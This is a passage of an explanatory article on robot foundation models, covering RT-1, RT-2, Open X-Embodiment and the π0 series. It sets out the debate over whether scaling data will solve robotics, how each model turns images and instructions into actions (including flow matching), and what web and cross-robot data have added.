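# Robot foundation models: RT-1, RT-2, Open X-Embodiment and π0

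## Learned robot policies and the dispute over scale

A robot foundation model is a single neural network, trained on a broad collection of data, that can control a robot through many tasks and sometimes control many different robots. The idea comes from language and vision, where large general models now tend to outperform systems built for one job. Researchers at Google, and then at the start-up Physical Intelligence, produced RT-1, RT-2, the RT-X models and π0 (pronounced "pi-zero") between 2022 and 2024. Roboticists disagree about whether general models will also come to outperform specialized ones in robotics, and those who think they will disagree about how long that will take.

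### Policies, demonstrations and bodies

A *policy* is the function that maps what a robot senses, and usually an instruction, to its next action. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) writes it as π. The robot receives an instruction *i*, such as a request to pick up a drink can, and a first camera image, $x_0$. At each step *t*, the policy turns the instruction and the images so far into a probability distribution over possible actions, $\pi(\cdot \mid i, x_0, \dots, x_t)$. The robot performs an action drawn from that distribution, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats until the run, called an episode, ends. The episode scores 1 if the robot carried out the instruction and 0 if it did not.

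Engineers can write a policy by hand, but the systems discussed here learn theirs mainly by *imitation learning*. A person steers the robot through a task, usually by remote control, while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements as a *demonstration*. Training then adjusts the network so that, at every recorded moment, it gives a high probability to the action the person chose. For RT-1 this means minimising the sum of $-\log \pi(a_t \mid i, x_0, \dots, x_t)$ over the steps of all the demonstrations, a procedure called behavioural cloning. Brohan and colleagues used only successful episodes, but this sum still measures how closely the policy matches the human operator's actions, not whether the gripper ends up holding the can.

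An *embodiment* is a robot's particular combination of arms, gripper, cameras and command format. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues point out in *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) that the same numerical command can produce very different motions on two robots. Partly for that reason, roboticists have usually trained a separate model for each robot and each application, and often for each room.

This is expensive because robot data is scarce. Model builders could collect text and pictures that people had already put on the web, but the joint movements of a robot arm opening a drawer have to be recorded in real time, on a machine that someone has to maintain. Brohan and colleagues needed 13 robots and 17 months to gather about 130,000 demonstrations. O'Neill and colleagues put benchmark datasets in vision at 5 to 18 million examples and in language at billions. They add that robot datasets also tend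 to be narrow, covering one room, one set of objects or a small range of tasks.

### Four projects in two years

RT-1 appeared in December 2022. Google trained it on demonstrations the company had collected itself, nearly all from one type of single-armed wheeled robot working in office kitchens. RT-2 followed in July 2023. Google built it by taking a *vision-language model* (VLM), which learns from web images and text and answers in text, and training it further until it could also output robot actions. Such a system is called a *vision-language-action model* (VLA).

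In October 2023, a collaboration of 21 institutions released Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of existing robot datasets, along with versions of RT-1 and RT-2 retrained on part of the pool. They were testing for *positive transfer*, in which a policy does better on one robot because its training included data from others. π0 followed in October 2024. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) started with a VLM and trained it on the Open X-Embodiment data plus about 10,000 hours of Physical Intelligence's own demonstrations.

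RT-1 and π0 share researchers as well as methods. Seven of the 24 π0 authors also co-wrote the RT-1 paper at Google, including Chelsea Finn, Karol Hausman and Sergey Levine. π0 is therefore more a continuation of Google's approach, by some of the same researchers and with more data, than an independent confirmation of it.

### What Sutton argued

People on every side of this argument cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The essay argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers plan as though the amount available to them were fixed, so they try to improve a system by building in what they know about the problem. This helps in the short term, but the gains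 later plateau, and a cruder method that can use more computation overtakes the system.

Sutton draws his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and names search and learning as two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit. He does not claim that more data always wins, and his essay mentions large training sets only once, in a sentence on speech recognition. Yet that looser reading has become common, even among careful people. Ken Goldberg, whose objections are discussed below, summarizes the essay as showing that "data" and end-to-end models have surpassed analytic work.

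The difference matters for robots because an imitation-trained policy is limited by the need for people at the controls rather than by computation. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton described language models as learning from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did", and contrasted this with learning from the consequences of one's own actions. His description also closely fits behavioural cloning. Sutton said it is an open question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, since they use enormous amounts of both computation and human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a host said that methods should scale with computation rather than with data, and Sutton amended this to "Rather than scaling with human input."

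On this reading, having a hundred teleoperators fold towels is a way of putting human knowledge into a machine, and Sutton's essay implies that the approach will eventually run into trouble. Six days after the essay came out, Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose companies built the Roomba, made a similar point in *A Better Lesson* but drew the opposite conclusion. He called it "sleight of hand" to say that learning removes the human contribution, because the work moves into assembling datasets, labelling them and designing the network. Image recognition, for instance, relied on networks that humans had designed to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks argued for counting all the resources a solution requires, including human ingenuity, and building knowledge in where that requires fewer.

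The π0 paper gives Brooks some support. Black and colleagues describe the training recipe, including the choice of which data to use at which stage, as "perhaps the most important ingredient" in a robot foundation model. Because that recipe involves a good deal of human judgement, the success of a model like π0 would be awkward evidence for the bitter lesson in its strict form. It doesn't refute Sutton, who never denied that algorithms need designing. Levine has meanwhile moved some way towards the kind of learning Sutton prefers. The abstract of Levine's 2026 talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, notes that most robot learning still relies on demonstrations and turns to ways for robots to improve from their own experience on the job.

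### The case for broad pre-training

The case for robot foundation models rests on an analogy with vision and language. Brohan and colleagues point out that in those fields, a model that can "sponge up" general patterns from broad data then needs much less data for any particular task. They argue that robotics has even more to gain from this approach because robot data is so expensive to collect, which makes it valuable to share data across tasks.

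O'Neill and colleagues extend the argument from tasks to robots. Each laboratory's data may be too narrow to teach general skills, but the laboratories' combined data covers many more rooms, objects and machines. They concede that the data pooled by 2023 might be too little for the kind of generalisation that language models show, and present it as a start.

Black and colleagues make the fullest case for training on broad data first. They suggest that a model for recognising birds in photographs works better if it is trained on all sorts of images and captions before specialising than if it is trained on birds alone, and that the same may hold for folding laundry. Broad data also helps robots in particular, they argue, because it is messier and includes mistakes and recoveries. Carefully collected demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a policy trained only on them doesn't learn what to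 do after dropping a shirt. Their plan is therefore to pre-train on everything and then fine-tune on the clean examples, hoping for a policy that is both fluent and resilient. In 2025 Levine told Patel that the aim was models that could in principle control any robot to perform any task.

Support for scaling data extends beyond these companies. At a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six researchers debated the proposition that data will solve robotics, with Goldberg moderating. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the exchange in *Data will solve robotics and automation*. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Russ Tedrake of MIT described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. With more demonstrations across more tasks, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that engineers had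 previously had to program. "Once you scale the data, surprising robustness emerges," Tedrake said. Aude Billard of EPFL, on the other side, argued that real-world robot data is scarce, simulation is limited, and physical tasks vary without end, so scaling data with no underlying structure risks brittle systems. Tedrake's robot coped with this kind of variation in apples, but the two sides dispute how much further the same method can extend.

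### Goldberg's hundred thousand years

Goldberg, of UC Berkeley and one of the many co-authors of Open X-Embodiment, agrees with Sutton about the long run but disagrees with the optimists about how soon it will arrive. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large VLM. The largest teleoperated robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data. (The 10,000 hours of data used to train π0 come to 1.1 years, so this is about right for 2025.) At that rate, collecting a robot dataset the size of ChatGPT's would take about 100,000 years.

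Goldberg took the estimate from a November 2024 post by Kevin Black, the first author of the π0 paper, so the two camps are working from the same number. The estimate is rough. The editorial counts text and images, whereas in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) Goldberg gets the same 100,000 years from text alone. It is also far from clear that an hour of reading and an hour of towel-folding are comparable quantities. The projection also assumes that collection never speeds up. If robots collected one year's worth of data in the first year and the amount doubled annually, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth in the seventeenth year. That would still fit Goldberg's forecast in the same interview that capable humanoids will not arrive within ten years.

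Goldberg thinks that neither of two cheaper sources of data, simulation and online video, is good enough for now. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but handling objects depends on tiny deformations and changing friction, which simulators get slightly wrong. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images remains an unsolved problem.

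Goldberg's proposed solution is to make robots useful first. Engineers would combine learning with what Goldberg calls good old-fashioned engineering, with separate modules for geometry, motion planning and control that can each be tested and repaired independently. Robots built this way can do paid work and record data as they do it. Parcel-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years. That is roughly twenty times what Physical Intelligence had collected for π0, but all of it comes from sorting parcels. Goldberg's argument depends on skills transferring to related tasks, and the example so far is that sorting data helped with stacking.

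Much of the industry hopes robots will eventually generate their own training data, but companies differ over how to reach that point. The newsletter Understanding AI describes companies that film people at work, hire operators to steer robots in homes and factories, or put workers in gloves and exoskeletons that capture their movements. Goldberg has not been persuaded, and he repeated his warning in a January 2026 interview with Euchner, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*.

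### Brooks and the missing sense of touch

If Brooks is right, 100,000 years of the present kind of data would not be enough either. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, returns to the quarrel with Sutton. Brooks argues that learning succeeded in speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways of capturing those signals. Telephone companies had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, cameras had been developed to capture what a viewer needs, and writing already recorded language. No one has a comparable technology for recording touch, storing it and playing it back. "Collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data," Brooks writes.

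Physiology provides evidence that touch matters. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

Brooks is writing mainly about Figure and Tesla, two companies that plan to train humanoid robots on video of people, and does not mention RT-1 or π0. His objection partly applies to them. π0 takes camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint angles as input, but no touch or force readings. However, it learns from robots that people were steering, so its training data includes the robots' actual motions, which a video of a human hand does not supply.

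Readers of Brooks's essay raised two reasonable objections. The first was that the woman in the film did light the match, even though she had spent her life relying on fingertips that had suddenly gone numb, and a machine trained without touch might learn to rely on other cues. The second was that sceptics once said much the same of language, claiming that no system could master it from text alone without experience of the things words refer to. Brooks concedes in the essay that language models defied that expectation. He partly answered the first objection when a reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch. She lives independently, he wrote, but cannot do what factory work or nursing demands, such as finding the right object in a bag by feel.

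Brooks accepts learning in principle, and speaks well of an MIT experiment in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached, so that touch sensors on the robot's fingers record each contact. Some in the data camp agree that touch matters. MIT CSAIL reports that in the Atlanta debate, Tedrake called for sensors that capture force and touch, and Daniela Rus, also of MIT, described recording fingertip pressure while volunteers cook. Brooks and the builders of π0 disagree about whether a robot can learn most of what it needs from camera images and joint angles.

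### What would settle it

Goldberg's ratio compares hours of robot data with all the text and images on the internet. A VLA has already learned from much of that text and imagery before it controls a robot. If that training helps it to act, and data from other robots helps too, much of the 100,000 years of data would not have to come from teleoperators. If the internet training mostly helps a robot to recognise a mug, and hardly helps it to pick one up, the gap is about as wide as Goldberg says.

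Researchers also disagree about whether gains continue as data and models grow. Black and colleagues maintain that the full benefits of large-scale pre-training often don't appear at small scale. They may well be right, but then a disappointing result from a small laboratory is only weak evidence against their position, and few groups can afford the large experiment. Brooks's view implies a limit on performance, at least on tasks that depend on touch, however much camera data is used for training.

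Whether anyone would notice such a ceiling depends on the tests. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes at length, says towels and T-shirts are forgiving because a robot can fold them with a simple pinch, a precision of one to three centimetres and no sense of touch in its fingers. Laundry is among the showpiece tasks for π0, but even a robot that became very good at it would not refute Brooks's objection.

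## How RT-1, RT-2 and π0 produce movement

RT-1, RT-2 and π0 each take a camera image and a request, such as "bring me the chocolate bar", turn them into numbers that control the robot's movement, and then repeat the process with a new image. They differ mainly in how they produce the numbers. RT-1 chooses each number from a fixed set of values, RT-2 writes the numbers out as if they were words, and π0 starts with random noise and refines it into about a second of motion.

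### RT-1: a menu of 256 values

RT-1 takes the last six camera images as input, each 300 by 300 pixels. Every image passes through EfficientNet, an image-recognition network already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. A separate language model turns the instruction into a list of numbers, which are used to scale and shift EfficientNet's internal signals. The instruction therefore affects what the network extracts from the image, and can strengthen features of the chocolate bar while weakening those of the cans. Brohan and colleagues set the layers that do this scaling and shifting to have no effect at the start of training, so that they wouldn't disrupt what EfficientNet had already learned.

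EfficientNet turns each image into a 9-by-9 grid of features, or 81 *tokens*. Tokens are the units taken in and put out by a Transformer, the type of network behind language models. A small module compresses the 81 tokens to 8 by learning which combinations matter, so six images produce 48 tokens. A Transformer with 19 million parameters (adjustable numbers) turns these into an action. The whole model has 35 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models.

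An RT-1 action consists of eleven numbers. Seven control the arm: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Three more move the wheeled base, and the last determines whether the robot moves its arm, moves its base or ends the episode. RT-1 divides the range of each number into 256 equal bins and assigns each bin a probability. Behavioural cloning adjusts these probabilities to match the operators' choices.

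Rounding to a bin loses very little precision. If one dimension covered 10 cm, each bin would be 100/256 ≈ 0.39 mm wide, and rounding to its centre would change the value by at most 0.2 mm. Folding a towel requires far less precision than that, so the bins probably don't keep RT-1 from dexterous work.

Bins also help when more than one action is correct. Suppose half the operators steer the gripper to the left of a can and half to the right. A network trained to predict a single number with the least squared error learns to predict the average, which sends the gripper straight into the can. RT-1 can instead assign half the probability to a leftward bin and half to a rightward one, then sample one of them. When Brohan and colleagues replaced the bins with a bell curve, which has only one peak, performance fell sharply.

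RT-1's solution is incomplete because it chooses each of the eleven numbers separately, so it could in principle combine the sideways motion of one route with the forward motion of the other. Brohan and colleagues also tried feeding earlier choices back into the network before making the next, but this didn't help overall and more than doubled the computing time. RT-1 chooses again from a new camera image three times a second, so a bad combination may not last long enough to do much harm.

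That rate of three actions a second (3 Hz) shaped much of the design. People took two to four seconds to carry out the instructions, and Brohan and colleagues judged that a robot needed at least 3 Hz to keep up, which left the network under 100 milliseconds to compute each action. Compressing the image tokens made the network 2.4 times faster, and reusing tokens from earlier images made it another 1.7 times faster. The finished network needs about 15 milliseconds per action. To keep its actions evenly spaced, the robot then waits until 280 milliseconds after the camera captured the image, the longest delay the team had observed. Gato, an earlier general-purpose model with 1.2 billion parameters, would have needed 1.9 seconds per action.

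RT-1's 130,000 demonstrations came mostly from mock kitchen counters, which the team called robot classrooms. Operators stood within sight of the robot and held two virtual-reality remotes, and the gripper copied their hand movements. To keep the data balanced, software chose each instruction and how to rearrange the scene. The dataset covers 744 instructions, but many are similar: 337 ask the robot to move one object near another, and only six ask it to open or close a drawer.

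### RT-2: actions written as text

RT-2 keeps RT-1's demonstrations and its 256 bins but replaces the network. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) started with two VLMs, PaLI-X (5 and 55 billion parameters) and PaLM-E (12 billion). They gave each model a camera image, asked in words what action the robot should take, and trained it to answer with eight numbers, which are enough because the base no longer moves.

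RT-2 needed no new layers to output actions, because a VLM already generates its output one token at a time from a vocabulary. It only needed 256 tokens to stand for the bins. PaLI-X has a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so RT-2 uses those number tokens for the bins. PaLM-E does not, so RT-2 repurposes its 256 least-used tokens and is trained to treat them as actions.

In one of the paper's examples, the instruction is "I'm hungry". A variant of RT-2 first writes a plan to pick up a chocolate bar, then the string `1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255`. The bins run from 0 to 255, so zero movement falls between 127 and 128 if it lies in the middle of the range. Assuming again that each position range covers 10 cm, or 5 cm either way, the string decodes as follows.

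| Number | What it controls | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continue or end the episode | Continue |
| 128 | Change in x | +0.2 mm |
| 124 | Change in y | −1.4 mm |
| 136 | Change in z | +3.3 mm |
| 121 | Rotation about x | Slight negative turn |
| 158 | Rotation about y | Larger positive turn |
| 111 | Rotation about z | Moderate negative turn |
| 255 | Gripper extension | Top of its range |

Google DeepMind's announcement, *RT-2 new model translates vision and language into action*, describes the first number as a flag for continuing or terminating. The 1 here presumably means "continue", since every example string in the paper begins with 1 and then specifies a movement.

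The position and rotation numbers are displacements from where the gripper is now. Each command moves the gripper a few millimetres, so reaching for the chocolate takes a long series of commands. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, clearly describes RT-2's cycle of image and command but treats the numbers as coordinates, which would mean that the same string always sent the gripper to the same point.

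Training on robot data alone risked erasing what the VLM had learned from the web. The researchers therefore mixed the original web data, such as captions and questions about pictures, into the robot training and adjusted the proportions so that robot examples appeared often enough. They call this co-fine-tuning. Because a robot can't execute ordinary words, the software restricts the model's output to valid action tokens for robot prompts.

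A large VLM slows the robot down. The 55-billion-parameter version doesn't fit on the computers that robots normally carry, so Google ran it on a cluster of its own AI chips in the cloud and sent the commands over the network. It produced one to three actions a second, and the 5-billion-parameter version produced about five. Generating the tokens one at a time adds to the delay. At one action a second, the robot may take a full second to respond when a can starts to slip. That is tolerable when moving snacks around a counter, but much less so when handling cloth.

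### π0: a second of motion at a time

π0 uses a smaller VLM and stops writing actions as text. Black and colleagues began with PaliGemma, an open-source model with 3 billion parameters, and added a second set of weights with 300 million, which they call the *action expert*. PaliGemma's weights process the instruction and two or three current camera images. The action expert handles the robot's joint angles and its actions.

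The two sets of weights interact only in the Transformer's attention layers, where tokens draw information from one another. Action tokens can draw on the images and the instruction, but not the reverse. PaliGemma therefore still works with the kinds of input it was trained on, and π0 can process the images and instruction once and reuse the result while it refines the actions.

π0 predicts 50 actions at a time, called an *action chunk*, rather than one. Most of its robots accept 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. The paper's figure of "up to 50 Hz" refers to this command rate. The robot carries out the first 25 actions before taking new images and computing a new chunk. π0 therefore receives new images only twice a second, less often than RT-1, although its commands are far more closely spaced. On the slower robots, which run at 20 Hz, it receives them every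 0.8 seconds.

π0 can compute a chunk of actions in only 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, so it could use new observations more often. Black and colleagues tried one way of combining overlapping chunks, but it made the policy perform worse, so they continued to run each stretch of 25 actions without using new observations partway through.

### Flow matching, with one number worked out

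π0 produces its chunks by *flow matching*, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. Let $A$ be a chunk from a demonstration, and let $\varepsilon$ be random noise of the same size. Training picks a value $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$$

At $\tau=0$ the blend is pure noise, and at $\tau=1$ it is the demonstrated action. As $\tau$ increases, the blend moves along a straight line, and differentiating the formula gives its velocity, $A-\varepsilon$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the blend, the value of $\tau$ and the observation $o$ (images, instruction and joint angles), and learns to predict that velocity by minimising

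$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau,o)-(A-\varepsilon)\right\rVert^2$$

When π0 controls a robot, there is no demonstration to blend in. It starts with fresh noise at $\tau=0$ and takes ten steps of size $\delta=0.1$, following the predicted velocity each time:

$$A^{\tau+\delta}=A^\tau+\delta\,v_\theta(A^\tau,o)$$

For a single number in the chunk, if the noise is −0.4 and the right action is 0.8, the velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2, and each of the ten steps adds 0.12. The value is −0.28 after one step, 0.2 after five and 0.8 after ten. A real network's predictions vary along the way, so the path is not quite straight.

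The formulas above use $A-\varepsilon$ for the target velocity, but the π0 paper prints $\varepsilon-A$. That cannot be right given the paper's own blend and update rule, because each step would subtract 0.12 and the value would end up at −1.6. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, the 2022 paper by Yaron Lipman and colleagues on which π0 draws, also places noise at time 0 and data at time 1. The reversed sign may come from the software. According to *pi0 / pi0.5 代码阅读笔记*, unofficial notes in Chinese on the released code, the program runs time from noise at 1 to action at 0, which makes $\varepsilon-A$ correct.

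π0 is trained with the same squared error that drove the gripper into the can earlier, but it avoids the problem because its network predicts a velocity from a partly formed action. If the leftward route is −1, the rightward route is +1 and both are equally common, the best prediction at the start points towards their average, 0, because the noise gives no information about which route to take. Halfway through, a blend of noise and action with the value 0.5 is about seven times as likely to come from a rightward demonstration as from a leftward one. The best prediction now leans strongly to the right, and the following steps move the value further that way. With different starting noise, the same process can produce the leftward route.

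π0 therefore draws from a distribution of movements, as RT-1 does, but without bins. It also refines all 50 actions together, with every action token able to draw on the others, so that the whole chunk can settle on one route.

Black and colleagues adapted the training to robots by drawing low values of $\tau$, where the blend is mostly noise, more often than high ones. They suggest that the average picture for a caption may be fairly easy to predict, so the noisiest stage needs less attention in image generation. A camera image narrows down the right action much more than a caption narrows down the right picture, which makes even the average action hard to learn.

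### From messy data to clean data

π0's training also differs from that of the Google models in the amount and variety of robot data. Physical Intelligence's own recordings contain 903 million timesteps, 797 million of them from two-armed robots, across seven types of robot and 68 tasks. The tasks are much broader than RT-1's 744 instructions. Clearing a table of assorted dishes and rubbish counts as one task, whereas RT-1's method of counting would split it by verb and object. Open datasets, including Open X-Embodiment, make up 9.1% of the training mixture. They usually record only 2 to 10 actions a second, but they cover a wide range of objects and places.

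Laundry folding was heavily overrepresented in π0's training data, and without weighting, the largest collections would dominate. Black and colleagues therefore weighted each combination of task and robot by $n^{0.43}$, where $n$ is its number of samples. A combination with a million samples has 100 times as much data as one with 10,000, but only about 7 times the weight ($100^{0.43}\approx7.2$). They list how to compose and weight the data as an open problem.

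The robots also need different numbers of commands. The largest takes 18: twelve for the joints of its two arms, two for the grippers, three for the base and one for raising the torso. For smaller robots, the researchers pad the list with zeros, so a single six-jointed arm with a gripper uses seven numbers and the other eleven are zero. This makes the lists equally long, but the network still has to learn from the images and joint angles how each body responds.

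Pre-training on this mixture gives a model that can attempt many tasks, but only at what Black and colleagues call "rudimentary proficiency". This is roughly what imitation should produce, because the data contains slow movements, clumsy grasps and several ways of folding the same shirt, and a model that imitates the data faithfully will reproduce all of them. Post-training therefore uses demonstrations that follow one consistent, fluent strategy, with about 5 hours of data for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest.

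For some long tasks, such as clearing a table, a separate VLM can break the job into short commands, like picking up a napkin, and pass them to π0 one at a time.

### What later models kept and changed

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) keeps π0's action expert, ten flow-matching steps, 50 Hz commands and zero padding, but changes how the model learns, partly by returning to RT-2's approach. During pre-training, the model writes its actions as discrete tokens with FAST, which compresses a whole chunk of actions, because VLAs train much faster on discrete tokens. Generating those tokens one by one is too slow for controlling a robot, so a second training stage adds the action expert and trains it by flow matching. The training data also includes web data again.

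π0.5 also takes over the job of the separate planning model. Given an overall instruction $\ell$, such as cleaning the kitchen, it first writes a short subtask $\hat\ell$, such as picking up a plate, and then produces actions $a$ for that subtask:

$$\pi(a,\hat\ell\mid o,\ell)=\pi(a\mid o,\hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell\mid o,\ell)$$

The variant of RT-2 that planned to fetch a chocolate bar did much the same.

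π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, is larger, with a 4-billion-parameter VLM and an action expert of 860 million. It still predicts 50 actions at a time but needs only five refinement steps. As Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in *π0.7*, it can also take in up to six past images from each camera, which restores the short memory that RT-1 had and π0 lacked. A separate image generator can supply pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, showing details that a verbal command leaves out, such as how to grip a fridge handle.

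The biggest change from π0 to π0.7 is how bad data is handled. π0 relied on post-training to steer it away from clumsy behaviour. π0.7 is trained on failures as well as successes, with labels in the prompt that give each episode's speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and whether the robot is making a mistake. At run time, the prompt specifies top quality, no mistakes and a faster pace than most of the recorded episodes. These labels allow Ai and colleagues to skip post-training for individual tasks.

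Some of the added data comes from earlier models that had improved through reinforcement learning, so π0.7 learns partly from robots' own experience, as Sutton would like. But people still grade the episodes and mark the mistakes. Labelling messy demonstrations now takes much of the judgement that people used to spend on choosing clean ones, and Brooks said we should count this kind of hidden human work.

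## What pooled data and larger scale have added

Google and Physical Intelligence have trained models with and without web data and recordings from other robots to test how much of Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap these sources can fill. Web data has mostly helped robots recognise things, while data from other robots has sometimes given them new skills.

### From the web to the robot

RT-1 and RT-2 learned from the same robot demonstrations, so comparing them gives some idea of what web training adds. On familiar instructions they did about equally well, with RT-1 succeeding in 92% of trials and the two main versions of RT-2 in 91% and 93%. Brohan and colleagues then tested objects, backgrounds and rooms that were not in the demonstrations. RT-1's average fell to 32%, while both versions of RT-2 averaged 62%. The hardest new setting was an office desk with monitors, where RT-1 succeeded in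 14% of trials and the 55-billion-parameter RT-2 in 35%.

The difference was larger when the robot needed knowledge from the web to follow the instruction, as when it was told to put a banana by the answer to two plus one. RT-1 scored 17% on these tests and the largest RT-2 scored 60%. RT-2 did best with symbols (82%) and worst with arithmetic (25%). But none of these tasks required a new movement. A robot that can push a can towards a bowl can also push it towards a picture of a heart, provided it can identify the right picture.

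Size alone doesn't explain RT-2's improvement over RT-1, although RT-2 is about 1,600 times larger. Brohan and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter version from scratch, without web data, and it averaged 9% success in the unfamiliar settings, well below RT-1. The same network with web training reached 44%. A network that large apparently can't learn much from 130,000 demonstrations unless it has already learned to interpret images. Size did help once the network had web training, as going from 5 to 55 billion parameters raised the average from 44% to just over 60%.

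The comparison probably understates the value of images from outside robotics, because RT-1's image network had already been trained on labelled photographs. When Google's researchers skipped this step, RT-1's success rate on new instructions fell from 76% to 43%.

Brohan and colleagues found that web training gave RT-2 no new motions. It did poorly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding. In one test, a related model correctly went to push a pen, but the pen then rolled off the table. Web data could help the robot choose an object, but the robot still needed demonstrations to learn how to move, so much of Goldberg's gap remains.

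### From one robot to another

If models have to learn movement from robot data, recordings from other robots are an obvious way to get more of it. Google tried this with RT-1 in 2022, using 209,000 recordings of Kuka industrial arms picking objects out of bins. The researchers converted the Kuka's commands to RT-1's format, mixed the recordings with RT-1's own demonstrations, and tested Google's robot on bin picking, which nobody had demonstrated on it. The robot succeeded in 28 of 72 attempts (39%), up from 16 (22%) without the Kuka data. Its success rate on its original tasks fell only from 92% to 90%.

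A policy trained on the Kuka data alone never succeeded on Google's robot. The policy needed the robot's own demonstrations to learn how its arm moves, and could then learn something about bins from the Kuka recordings. The researchers also made the transfer easier by colouring the gripper grey and adding wires to make Google's robot look more like a Kuka.

Adding 518,000 simulated episodes of picking up new objects to RT-1's training data raised the real robot's success with those objects from 23% to 87%. Success rose less, from 7% to 33%, when the instruction used the same objects in a skill that the simulation had not covered, such as moving one next to another.

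Open X-Embodiment made it possible to try pooling on a much larger scale. O'Neill and colleagues converted 60 datasets from 34 laboratories into one format, for a total of more than a million episodes from 22 embodiments, including two-armed and four-legged robots. The collection is uneven, because two types of robot supply the most episodes and most of the skills involve picking things up and putting them down. The experiments used an early version with 12 of the datasets, covering nine robot arms.

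To train one network on data from all nine robots, Open X-Embodiment reduced every action to the seven numbers that RT-1 uses for its arm. It rescaled each dataset's numbers but did not align the coordinate frames, and the same number may represent a position in one dataset and a speed in another. The network must therefore infer from the camera image which robot it is controlling and what the numbers mean for that robot. This makes successful transfer more impressive, but it may also lead the network to learn each laboratory's data as a separate problem.

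RT-1-X is RT-1 retrained on the pooled data. In five laboratories with small datasets, its mean success rate was 50% higher, in relative terms, than that of either the laboratory's own method or an RT-1 trained only on that laboratory's data. RT-1 and RT-1-X have the same design, so the improvement over RT-1 must come from the extra data.

Where a robot already had plenty of data, pooling made RT-1 worse:

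| Test | RT-1, that dataset only | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues attribute the losses to RT-1-X's size, since 35 million parameters may be too few for nine robots. RT-2-X, which has 55 billion parameters and web training, recovers the lost performance. The researchers conclude that pooling can help even data-rich robots if the model is large enough, but this table is weak evidence for that. RT-2-X beats RT-1 in only one row, and its size and web training could explain that result without the pooled data.

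The better evidence comes from testing Google's robot on tasks missing from its own demonstrations. O'Neill and colleagues chose objects and skills that appear in Bridge, a dataset recorded on the small WidowX arm, but not in Google's data. They call these emergent skills. The table below gives the scores on these skills and on the earlier tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms.

| Model | Robot data | Image history | Emergent skills | Unfamiliar settings |
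|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 billion | Google's only | No | 27.3% | 62% |
| 55 billion | Pooled | No | 75.8% | 61% |
| 55 billion | Pooled, without Bridge | No | 42.8% | 54% |
| 5 billion | Pooled | No | 14.5% | 30% |
| 5 billion | Pooled | Yes | 44.4% | 52% |
| 5 billion, no web training | Pooled | Yes | 0% | 1% |

Pooling raised the emergent-skills score from 27.3% to 75.8%, and removing the Bridge dataset eliminated about two thirds of that gain, which shows that recordings of one robot changed what another could do. But pooling did not improve performance in unfamiliar settings, where the score went from 62% to 61%. The pool seems to have helped mainly because it contained the missing skills. That is useful, but it falls short of the general improvement that the analogy with language models would suggest.

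Model size mattered even more than O'Neill and colleagues' comparison implies. They reported 75.8% for the 55-billion-parameter model and 44.4% for the 5-billion-parameter one, but only the smaller model saw recent images as well as the current one. Without the recent images it scored 14.5%, lower than the larger model scored without any pooled data, so the pooled data was not much use to a model that small.

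These experiments tested only robots that were in the training data. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested unseen robots, but for walking. They trained one policy on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it could then control real robots it had never encountered. Adding more bodies helped more than adding more data on a few bodies. However, the policy learned to walk in simulation, which even Goldberg agrees works well. Whether training on a thousand kinds of gripper would bring the same benefit for handling objects remains unknown from this study.

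### What pre-training added to π0

π0 was a test of whether pooled data gives a policy a head start on a new task. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned it on jobs ranging from folding towels, which resembles the shirt folding in its pre-training data, to replacing a roll of paper towels, which resembles nothing there. For comparison, the company trained the same network on each new task without the robot pre-training. The pre-trained version usually did better, and sometimes scored twice as much.

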